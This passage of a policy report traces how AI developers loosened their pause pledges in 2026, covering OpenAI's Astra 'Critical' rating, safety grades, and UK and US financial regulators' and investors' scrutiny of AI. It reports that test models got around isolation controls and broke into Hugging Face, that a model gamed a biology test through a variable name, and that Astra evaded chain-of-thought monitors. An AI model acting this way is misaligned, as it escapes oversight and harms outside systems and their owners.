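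Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic said it would no longer abide by it even if development outpaced its safety measures, and blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

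Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the old promise to pause with other promises. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and rules for publishing Risk Reports, including how the company chooses outside reviewers and what it may redact. A separate appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Much of this is easier to check than a promise to pause, because readers can see whether a report was published and whether an outsider reviewed it. But a company can publish an alarming report on time and keep training, which the 2023 text did not allow.

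In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models. He expected the company to instead make arguments that it found reasonable and decide that the benefits exceeded the risks. But he gave it credit for honesty, because he thought it was better to retract a promise openly than to break it quietly later or change the policy without notice just before a release.

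Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fifth version in less than five months, after four in the previous two and a half years. Some of the edits were stylistic, but anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy now has to specify which month's version they mean. In March, Anthropic also published new rules that gave staff more ways to report a suspected breach of the policy and let them ask about a possible violation informally. These rules may be important because staff can see breaches that no outside reader of a Risk Report would notice.

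### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's December 2023 Preparedness Framework, its first, rated the risk of its models from low to critical. OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) put it. This limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could still be released if its safeguards were good enough. If the remaining risk was critical, OpenAI could not develop the model further.

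In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this scheme with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which keeps the High and Critical levels but drops low and medium. The company said the dropped levels had played no part in how it worked. Safeguards at both remaining levels must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

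*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, described the new text as clearly better than the old. The new version prominently addressed the danger that a model might act against OpenAI's wishes while staff were using it inside the company, which the 2023 version had barely mentioned. But the post said that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

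The most disputed addition was a clause on "marginal risk". If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
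- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune said the clause would let OpenAI consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. The text is narrower than that, because it also requires OpenAI to have better safeguards than its rival.

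Under the third condition, the least careful developer sets the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50. The condition would allow OpenAI to block only 60, and if another company released a model that blocked 20, only 30. The first condition should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and each careless release makes it easier to meet because OpenAI compares its own effect with a world that is already more dangerous.

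In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices line up with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond what the law required.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework has become broader and more conditional. In the first version, published in May 2024, the company wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would either pause further deployment or development, or add protocols. The second option already allowed it to continue. In the February 2025 version, the company presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

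Google DeepMind has also added risks to its framework. The Future of Life Institute credits it with covering manipulation, models that act against their developer's intentions, and the use of models inside the company. But the institute's reviewers could not tell which body at the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

The institute lists Meta among the companies that have weakened or voided their pledges to pause, though it found Meta's newer framework more detailed about how harm could occur. xAI had made a weaker commitment, saying only that it "may" shut a system down. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds were effectively non-binding.

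### Whether a lone pause does any good

Anthropic defended the rewrite of its safety policy by arguing that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026) quotes the company's post in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.

If three developers are within a few months of each other and the most careful one stops for a year, a company with weaker safeguards still develops the dangerous capability, perhaps a few months later. Meanwhile, the careful company loses revenue, staff and the chance to study the newest models, which is hard to do without having one. Governments may also pay less attention to it once it has fallen behind. The 2023 promise made more sense if other developers would come to agree about the risks, and Anthropic said that the consensus it had hoped for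 had not formed.

Companies also set their early thresholds before they had models to measure against them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical. The tests that companies use to apply the thresholds also become less reliable over time. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both tests it had used to decide whether a model reached its High threshold for hacking, because new models scored too well for the results to be informative. It retired a biology test partly because some versions of a model had used a variable name in the test's software to infer how many correct answers to look for. A company that promises to halt at a badly set threshold may stop harmless work or miss a dangerous model.

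Critics reply that Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. A pledge to pause matters only when a company would lose something by pausing, and it would lose the most when rivals are close behind. So a pledge that a company drops because of competition fails in the situation it was meant for. Each retreat also makes the next one easier to defend, because every company can now point to others that have avoided firm commitments.

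The argument against a company pausing alone is much stronger for an open-ended stop than for a delay of a few weeks. A company would give up far less by promising a pause of fixed length, or one that begins when named rivals agree to the same. If the thresholds were badly drawn, the company should redraw them and keep its promise about what happens when a model crosses one.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

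The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in July 2026, in the latest edition of its twice-yearly index. Seven outside experts assessed the companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than people), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades without publishing the individual ones.

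The Future of Life Institute published these results:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
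| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Only Meta's grade improved, while four companies' grades fell. The top three have become fairly good at telling people about risks, and they did best on information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+. They did worst on existential safety, and the reviewers think they have no adequate plan to control the risks they disclose.

The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain red lines, even as leading companies publicly called for a pause. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

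The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge, and Axios pointed out that several of its graders share those concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is an overstatement for at least OpenAI, whose policy rules out any change that would meaningfully increase the overall risk.

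Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers decide which safeguards to add. This may explain some of Mistral's low grades, but not its lack of a safety framework, since Meta published one while also publishing the weights of its Llama models. The graders' opinions probably affected the letter grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's old and new policies.

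### Models that reached outside systems

The index's evidence ended a few weeks before the year's most serious incidents. It recommended, among other things, that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model inside the company before staff used it widely.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one it has since deactivated, had accessed Hugging Face in a break-in that began during a hacking test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

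Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models also breached real systems during tests. Anthropic had accidentally given them internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. Meta separately reported similar incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Of the two cases described in detail, OpenAI's is more worrying because its models got past barriers that the company thought would hold, though the difference may not matter much to the owners of the affected systems.

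Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but it is limited reassurance, because outsiders depend on isolation and monitoring when a model is tested with safeguards off. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools.

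In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had already warned that models able to bypass measures such as isolation and monitoring could compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. But the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by a model rated High only for "large-scale internal deployment", which left room to argue about whether a test counted.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automatic monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as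 the work it monitors.

### Astra reaches "Critical"

While OpenAI was dealing with the breach, its staff were testing Astra, a more capable model that was not involved. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

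For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk, both during development and before release. OpenAI said that it had no such model yet and that it expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

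OpenAI's own announcements give this sequence for 2026:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Confirmed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
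| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI did pause, but the framework does not seem to have caused all of the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave the company time to secure its training systems. OpenAI held back a large training run for longer, but that run was for future versions of Astra, so this did not delay the model it was about to sell. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

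The rating looks cautious, because OpenAI could have cited some of the test results to justify rating Astra only High. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra broke into a version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12. The outside evaluator Irregular found Astra much stronger than its predecessor. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and its predecessor solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

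### Did OpenAI do what its framework required?

On a strict reading of its framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, when it could no longer rule out that the model was Critical, but it didn't. In OpenAI's defence, the framework requires a halt only once a model has reached the threshold. If a model only "appears likely" to reach a threshold, the company must start work on safeguards, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that it at least started that work.

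OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient. By the published dates, the duty to halt therefore never applied. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the rating to avoid a halt, and it had disclosed its suspicion that the model was Critical the day after reaching it. But a company that decides both when a model is Critical and when its safeguards are sufficient can always avoid a halt by announcing the two decisions together.

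Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted off-limits systems 56% of the time with its safeguards off, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework doesn't specify what results would have been inadequate. The 2023 version at least set a target by requiring OpenAI to conclude that the remaining risk was no more than medium.

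OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and that it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when researchers instructed it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to warn that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings.

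OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and the company's leadership decided. Astra went first to a small set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a group of testers, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that this would also keep some businesses and agencies from using them for defence.

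The clearest shortfall was in updating the framework. OpenAI had expected to do this before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was only starting. It had not promised the update, but with one, outsiders could have seen what a Critical standard was before OpenAI decided that it had met one.

OpenAI did not visibly rely on the rival clause. It was the first company to give a model this rating, so it had no careless competitor to cite. The harder test will come when another developer reaches the same level and can cite Astra as an existing risk.

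### Why OpenAI paused and Anthropic did not

Four days before OpenAI confirmed that it had paused some of its training, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. OpenAI paused even though it was seen as the less strict of the two companies. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause, but only if its safeguards fell behind. Its later position does not contradict that promise, though Anthropic itself judged whether the safeguards had kept up.

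OpenAI had reasons to slow down that were unrelated to its framework. It had just broken into another company's systems by accident, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

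The episode also weakens the claim that pausing alone would do a company too much harm. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research", yet it released its most capable model within four weeks of first raising the alarm. A pause of several months might have had a different outcome.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration, and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

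In November, OpenAI let four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups may be able to answer some of the questions that the Astra release left open. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December, so its Critical models remained under a version written before it had any such models.

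## 2024 to 2026: Banks, insurers and legislators on AI risk

Legislators have more power over banks and insurers than over AI developers. OpenAI can answer a letter about its safety framework with few details, but a bank needs a licence, and its supervisors can inspect its records and order it to fix any problems they find. In 2025 and 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States examined AI risk by looking at the financial firms that buy AI, depend on it and help fund it.

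Amazon's cloud business told British MPs that, besides customer chatbots, financial firms were using AI to process documents, assess loans, manage risk and analyse markets (Financial Institutions News, *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*). By mid-2026 Bank of America had approved more than 300 uses of AI and JPMorgan had nearly 1,000 running (Almazora, 2026, *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking*).

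Many firms also rent their computing from the same few suppliers, so one outage could hit many of them at once. The British Treasury found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on the same four cloud providers (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). Banks also attract hackers. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Finally, lenders help finance data centres and would share the losses if the AI boom ended badly.

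### The Treasury Committee's three requests

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, opened an inquiry into AI in February 2025. It published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), on 20 January 2026. The committee concluded that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets. The MPs criticised a "wait and see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

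The committee made three main requests. The law firm HFW noted in *AI in financial services* that the committee cannot impose legal obligations, so the requests were not binding.

| What the committee asked for | Official reply, April 2026 | What followed by early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific stress tests by the Bank and the FCA | The Bank agreed that such tests were valuable, and was adding AI scenarios to its wider work | Supervisors pressed banks to improve their recovery plans |
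| FCA guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on what senior managers must understand | The FCA pointed to its existing rules and to a review of AI's long-term effects | The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October |
| The Treasury to name major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026 | The Treasury was gathering evidence and expected its first decisions that year | The Treasury named nine suppliers, including four cloud providers |

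This is a better result than most of the letters to AI developers achieved, though the government was already preparing some of it. Unlike the request for stress tests, the requests for FCA guidance and for naming critical suppliers had a deadline, which makes it easier for outsiders to check whether the authorities met them.

### Stress tests and the charge of waiting

In an ordinary stress test, a regulator describes a severe recession or market crash, and banks work out how much they would lose. An AI version might assume that many trading agents react to the same bad news by selling the same shares. Their sales would push the price down, prompting them to sell more.

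Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told the committee that the Bank was studying this kind of herding through simulations with foreign counterparts. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) also described "scenario analysis" of how AI might affect the economy and financial markets, which would feed into the Bank's broader stress tests. But she did not promise a separate AI test, and scenario analysis can improve the Bank's own thinking without showing which firms would struggle.

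The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the phrase "wait and see". The Treasury said it supported safe adoption of AI, not adoption at any cost, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026) contains the full replies.

Breeden gave a long list of the Bank's work. In 2023 it issued principles for banks on managing model risk, partly with AI in mind. It then set up a consortium with the FCA to study problems such as dependence on outside model providers, and held round tables with banks and insurers. It also planned a fourth survey of AI use, which the Bank and the FCA have since published as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). But apart from the principles, most of this work is monitoring and consultation, which is close to what the MPs were complaining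 about.

The Bank of England had a stronger argument about timing. In April it had evidence that financial firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system, and rules written too early might not suit the technology firms end up using. Bank of America's staff may send AI tools 400,000 prompts a day, but using AI for tasks like drafting memos is unlikely to cause a market crash. Agents that trade or make payments are a bigger concern, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for more work on both.

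Breeden also warned that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". Sources told Anand and colleagues that by October, the Bank and the European Central Bank feared AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected. An executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months. This supports the committee's sense of urgency but not necessarily its remedy, because much of the October concern was about cyberattacks, and the MPs had mainly wanted their stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks.

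### Nine critical suppliers

A critical third party is a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. When the Treasury names one, the Bank, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee the services it sells to the financial sector. The regulators published their rules for this in November 2024, but by January 2026 the Treasury had not named any, and the MPs asked why it had been so slow.

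The first four designations as critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, through their European or British companies. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These five mostly supply data, payment systems and investment software.

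The Treasury therefore met the committee's deadline for cloud providers but only partly met its request on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Google and Microsoft are, but the oversight covers only specific systemic services, so it does not automatically extend to every AI model they sell. The Treasury may not yet consider any AI developer critical enough to designate. Breeden said regulators could oversee one if a failure of its AI services threatened financial stability. The law does not limit the number of designations, but the government expects the list to stay small.

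The oversight is also about resilience, meaning whether a service keeps running and how it recovers if it fails. A developer could satisfy a regulator on resilience and still release a model that helps criminals break into banks.

Financial firms remain responsible for checking their own suppliers, as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* explains. This gives a bank a legal reason to ask an AI developer for test results before buying a model, and to write the developer's safety promises into the contract. A large bank has a good chance of getting both, but a small insurer that buys a standard subscription probably has to accept the developer's terms.

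A joint group of British authorities and financial firms has published a voluntary "Shared Responsibility Model", an agreed baseline for how firms and their AI suppliers should divide the work of managing security risks. It could settle, for example, who has to notice a stolen password. Breeden mentioned it as evidence of progress, but she did not say how many firms or suppliers had adopted it or whether anyone checks that they follow it, so outsiders cannot tell from her remarks whether they do.

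### What the industry asked for

The newly designated suppliers publicly welcomed oversight. Form3's chief legal officer called the regime "an important step" in strengthening Britain's financial infrastructure. Bloomberg's European director said "a coherent global approach will be key", which sounds like a request to avoid different rules in every country. The Treasury consulted suppliers before naming them and said this had helped keep its decisions proportionate. Those consultations would be better evidence of what the companies wanted than their press statements.

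The trade body TheCityUK made a submission to the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*. TheCityUK's members wanted to know how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime applied to particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies were involved. The Consumer Duty requires firms to work towards good outcomes for their retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm.

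TheCityUK's members disagreed about how much clarity they wanted. Some saw value in realistic, non-binding examples. Others wanted the FCA to act only on clearly defined problems backed by evidence, and warned that extra explanation must not become "de facto prescriptive rules".

The result suited both groups fairly well. In June an FCA official wrote that "we are not going to introduce new regulations for AI" (FOW, 2026). The review, led by Sheldon Mills, left both regimes unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes for firms.

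This does not show that lobbying decided the outcome. The FCA had already explained in 2024, before the review began, how its existing rules covered AI. Using examples is also defensible, because a rule written for today's chatbots may not suit next year's agents, but a firm can treat an example as optional. The committee had wanted to know how well senior managers must understand the AI they oversee, and a bank executive facing a penalty would also want a definite answer.

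Breeden told the MPs that industry had "specifically welcomed" the Bank's flexible approach. Most regulated firms prefer flexible rules, so this is weak evidence that the approach is safe. It is better evidence that current rules do not hinder responsible firms, which the Bank also has to consider because it is supposed to support competition and growth.

One part of the Mills Review could lead to firmer action. The FCA agreed to review its "perimeter", the limits of what it regulates, within three to six months of the report's publication in July. This matters for a general-purpose chatbot that helps someone choose a pension, because its developer may not be a regulated financial firm.

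In November the Treasury also reappointed two bank technology executives, Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan, as its AI champions for financial services, according to Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026). Their job is to speed up the adoption of AI. They know the practical obstacles well, but they come from firms that stand to gain from using AI with fewer restrictions.

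### Lending to the AI boom

Breeden's reply to the MPs also covered how AI infrastructure was financed. Large technology companies had paid for most of it from their own cash and from share sales, but borrowing was growing quickly. Private markets, which include investment funds that lend outside the banking system, provided a material part of the borrowing. Breeden warned that if borrowing continued to grow as forecast, a fall in AI-related share prices could do more damage to the British economy.

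Lenders could also lose money if AI does very well. Private credit funds have lent more and more to software companies, and AI may take some of those companies' customers. Fears of this contributed to a sell-off in software shares early in 2026 and to doubts about the value of some private loans. A bank might therefore be exposed to losses in either case, from loans for data centres that nobody needs or from loans to software firms that AI has made obsolete.

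The pledges that AI developers have signed, including those made at Seoul, offer little protection against this risk. They concern what models can do and how companies test them, while the risk comes from how much everyone has borrowed, so a developer could keep every pledge and still default on a loan.

### American examiners and senators

American regulators also stepped up their questions to banks about advanced AI models in 2026. According to Anand and colleagues, three top regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

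Pape (2026) noted in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance throughout the year. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, so they cannot give an agent unrestricted control over deposits. But without specific guidance, a bank has to guess which controls its examiner will consider adequate, and two examiners may disagree.

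In October Senator Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to scrap recent policies that made it harder for bank examiners to criticise weak controls and to escalate the matter if a bank does not fix them. She said the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

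If examiners must show likely financial harm before criticizing a bank's AI or cybersecurity, the criticism may come too late to be useful, because a weakness may cause no losses until somebody exploits it. The usual argument for this higher bar is that examiners should concentrate on serious financial dangers and spend less time on paperwork, which is reasonable for a bank with badly formatted records. Warren could only request a change, because a committee's senior minority member cannot order regulators to change their policies.

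On 23 July, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who sits on the Banking and Finance committees, announced a package of six new bills, along with planned legislation and some earlier proposals (PYMNTS, *Top Democrat Unveils AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk*, 2026). Its subjects included AI agents, financial fraud, data centres and the cybersecurity of frontier models.

The part aimed most directly at finance was the bipartisan Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Warner planned to reintroduce. It would require financial regulators to address AI-generated content that could disrupt markets. A fake video of a central banker announcing an emergency rate rise, for example, might do so within minutes. The danger is real but fairly narrow, and the bill as described would do nothing about a bank that depends too heavily on one AI supplier.

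### The attorneys general write to Congress

In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general, who enforce state consumer-protection law, called on Congress to regulate AI immediately. The group included those of California, New York, Illinois and Oklahoma. They warned that unchecked development threatened the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security.

Most of their evidence came from the July break-in at Hugging Face and the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. They argued that OpenAI's agents had done things that would probably have been crimes if a person had done them. They also blamed developers for training models by rewarding them for reaching a goal, which can teach them to take reckless shortcuts. None of these incidents involved a bank, so the financial danger is an inference, though a fair one, since an agent that can use stolen credentials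 to enter one company can try the same thing at another.

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), they wanted any federal law to include:

- federal oversight of safety tests and standards, led by experts and based on consistent benchmarks;
- a government-led response to incidents, with public findings;
- safety infrastructure, and experienced leaders who can make critical decisions without pressure to maximise profit;
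- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence;
- no federal override of state AI laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

The second demand addresses a weakness in the voluntary system, which let OpenAI choose much of what the public and outside investigators could see after the Hugging Face incident. A government investigation with published findings would reduce that control. The last demand would preserve and extend the attorneys general's own powers, so they have an interest in it, but it would also keep enforcement from depending on one federal agency's priorities.

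### Jamie Dimon's coalition

In July 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, began calling the heads of large banks and technology firms to invite them into a coalition on AI risk. By early August more than 40 companies from banking, energy, utilities, telecommunications and transport had joined, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The coalition grew out of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which JPMorgan had helped to found with Mastercard and Berkshire Hathaway Energy.

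The members wanted a shared understanding of how companies use AI, what risks it creates and what safeguards they need. They also planned to coordinate with federal regulators. Recent cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states had made information-sharing more urgent. Dimon had said in July that Anthropic's Mythos model amounted to "giving ballistic missiles to individuals".

This was a very weak promise, because a company could hardly fail to work towards a shared understanding. Almazora describes no agreed text, deadline or duty to report, so members had no written commitment to keep or abandon, and outsiders could not tell whether a member had done anything. But that account dates from August, a few weeks after the first calls, when the coalition could hardly have had results to show.

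The coalition could still influence developers, because most of its members buy AI rather than train it. If forty large customers agreed not to buy from a developer that refuses outside testing, they would put more pressure on it than another letter from Congress would. The members could also use their joint contact with regulators to argue for lighter rules. If the coalition published its members, safeguards and requests to government, outsiders could see which of these it was doing.

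In a separate effort, banks were testing frontier models for security vulnerabilities. Major banks had helped test Mythos early on, which gave them a chance to find weaknesses before attackers could use similar tools. This testing is more concrete than a shared understanding, but its value depends on whether the banks fix the flaws it reveals, and they have good reason not to publish those they haven't fixed.

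### Plans for a severe incident

By October 2026 the largest American banks were also planning for the "day after" an AI catastrophe, including how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating during a large attack (Mills, 2026, *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*). These plans are not really voluntary, because financial firms count as critical infrastructure and so have to plan for severe scenarios, and supervisors can ask whether the plans are good enough.

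The public has much less information. Mills gives the aims of the plans but no test results or targets, such as how many hours a bank could go without processing payments. Full details would help attackers, but a bank could still publish a target recovery time and say whether it met the target in its last exercise.

Meanwhile, some customers had started giving AI agents their bank passwords. Banks noticed unvetted agents in customers' accounts, and some appeared to have done things nobody had asked for. Banks also insisted that they had seen no "rogue" agents and no hack affecting customers' money, though this reassurance is based on their own account. Their two statements can both be true if "rogue" means an agent acting without any customer's permission, but an agent that is allowed only to check a balance and then moves money is also worrying.

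JPMorgan and other banks began blocking AI agents, and told customers never to share a password with any person or thing. The banks pointed to services that let an app read a balance but not move money. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected, saying banks should let customers grant, limit and revoke an agent's access. He accepted read-only access as an interim step, but called it irresponsible to confuse authorised agents with cyberattacks.

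The banks are right that blocking agents helps protect customers from theft, since a password gives an agent far more access than most tasks need. But they also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Many households leave cash in accounts that pay little interest, which gives banks a cheap source of money to lend. An agent could move that cash to a better-paying account every night, which would cut into banks' profits. One economist has suggested that many agents doing this at once could cause a bank run.

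## 2024 to 2026: Investors and insurers as a check on AI developers

AI developers need capital and insurance, which gives investors, lenders and insurers some leverage over them. Shareholders can vote at annual meetings and question managers in private, and investors can sue if the company misled them. Lenders can attach conditions to a loan, and insurers can refuse cover or charge more for it. Any of these groups could in principle insist that a developer keep its safety pledges.

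OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shareholders for most of this period, so most of the shareholder votes on record are from Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple.

### What shareholders asked for

Shareholders in an American company can put a proposal on the ballot if they have owned enough stock for long enough. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore one that wins a majority, though directors who do so risk losing votes at the next election.

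| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Support | Estimate without founder-class votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | – |
| Apple, 2025 | A report on the ethical use of data in AI | about 11% | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on oversight of data used in AI | 13.4% | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on whether its checks stop customers from using AI and cloud services to violate human rights | 26.3% | – |
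| Amazon, 2026 | A report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
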